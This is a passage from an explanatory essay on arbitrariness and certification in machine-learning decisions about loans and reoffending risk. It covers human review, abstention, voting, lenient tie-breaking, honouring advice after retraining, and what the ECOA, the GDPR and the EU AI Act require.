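A certified decision can also be discriminatory. Take a logistic regression with no bias term and score z = x − 2s, where x measures ability to repay and s is 1 for women and 0 for men. Let the radius be 0.1. A woman with x = 1 scores −1, and her score stays between −1.2 and −0.8 over the box, so her refusal is certified. A man with the same x scores between 0.9 and 1.1, so his approval is certified. The penalty for being a woman is too large for any small change to the weights to remove. Discrimination in real models is seldom this blatant, but biased labels can have a similar effect. If police arrest one group more readily,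 every accurate model of re-arrest will tend to rate that group as riskier, so all these models may agree.

### What to do with the cases that fail

When an institution can't certify a decision but still has to make one, Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a person review cases with a high conflict ratio. This helps only if the reviewer doesn't simply follow the model's score. Lee and colleagues tested whether admissions officers do so by showing them the score from one of the two models, chosen at random for each applicant. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

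The result is encouraging but less conclusive than it sounds, because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in and the margin of error allows an effect of up to 1.1 percentage points, about a quarter of that rate. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no rule tied their decision to the score. A loan officer who has a few minutes and little information beyond the model's inputs may rely on the score more heavily. Reviewers also introduce their own inconsistencies. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

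Abstaining when models disagree makes it clear that a case needs review. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten networks and accepted a diagnosis only when all of them agreed. This generally made the remaining diagnoses more accurate and more stable, but left more patients without one. Among the ten loan applicants, the three models agree on seven, and six of those decisions are right. The wrong decision, for person 5, never reaches a reviewer, and the other three people have to wait. Some groups may also have to wait more often than others. In data on violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people.

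Voting avoids the delay. A majority of the three models approves persons 1 to 4 and refuses the rest, which is correct for nine of the ten. The combined model still depends on which models are included, though less than a single model depends on its seed. It is also harder to explain, and the bank would have to compute and certify its advice for the whole group of models.

The institution could instead resolve every disagreement in the person's favour. Singh and Castillo gave each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigned. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly labelled as likely to do so was 27.8 per cent, down from 43.0 per cent with their single scoring systems. But the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. For the 1,881 people in the test, that means about 200 fewer false alarms and 77 more missed reoffenders. The tool in use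 missed 84.3 per cent of reoffenders, far more than even this lenient policy.

The policy worked well partly because most released prisoners don't reoffend, so the lenient answer is usually right. Most borrowers repay too, but defaults are expensive for a lender. Of the ten applicants, the rule would approve person 4, but also persons 6 and 7, who would both default. The argument for leniency is also stronger when the decision is a punishment and the law already gives people the benefit of the doubt.

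After retraining, the bank must decide whether to honour advice that the new model rejects, a dilemma that Leofante described. A promise to honour it protects the applicant however the weights change, which no certificate can do. Certification makes the promise cheaper for the bank. If 1,000 people follow uncertified advice and half of it fails, the bank must make 500 loans that its new model would reject. If the advice is certified and 97 per cent of it remains valid, the bank must make only 30 such loans. Some of those 30 people may be unable to repay, and honouring the advice would then harm them as well as the bank.

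### What the law requires of explanations

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant the right to the specific reasons for the refusal. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Neither provision requires a lender to say what change would lead to approval or specifies how long such advice must stay valid.

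The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". That duty concerns the performance of the system as a whole, so a retrained model could be just as accurate as the old one and still reject somebody who had followed the old one's advice.

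Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act also concerns individuals, because Articles 11 and 13 call for information about performance on "specific persons". They propose conflict ratios as one way to provide it. However, the provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that using the ratios to decide which cases need human review goes beyond what the Act requires of the institutions that use these systems. There is still little legal work on the subject. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines Canadian employment law, found little earlier discussion of arbitrariness caused by multiplicity.

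A certificate would not meet the duty to give reasons either. If a lender tells an applicant that every model in its set produces a refusal, she learns that the refusal is stable, but not whether her income, her debts or something else led to it.
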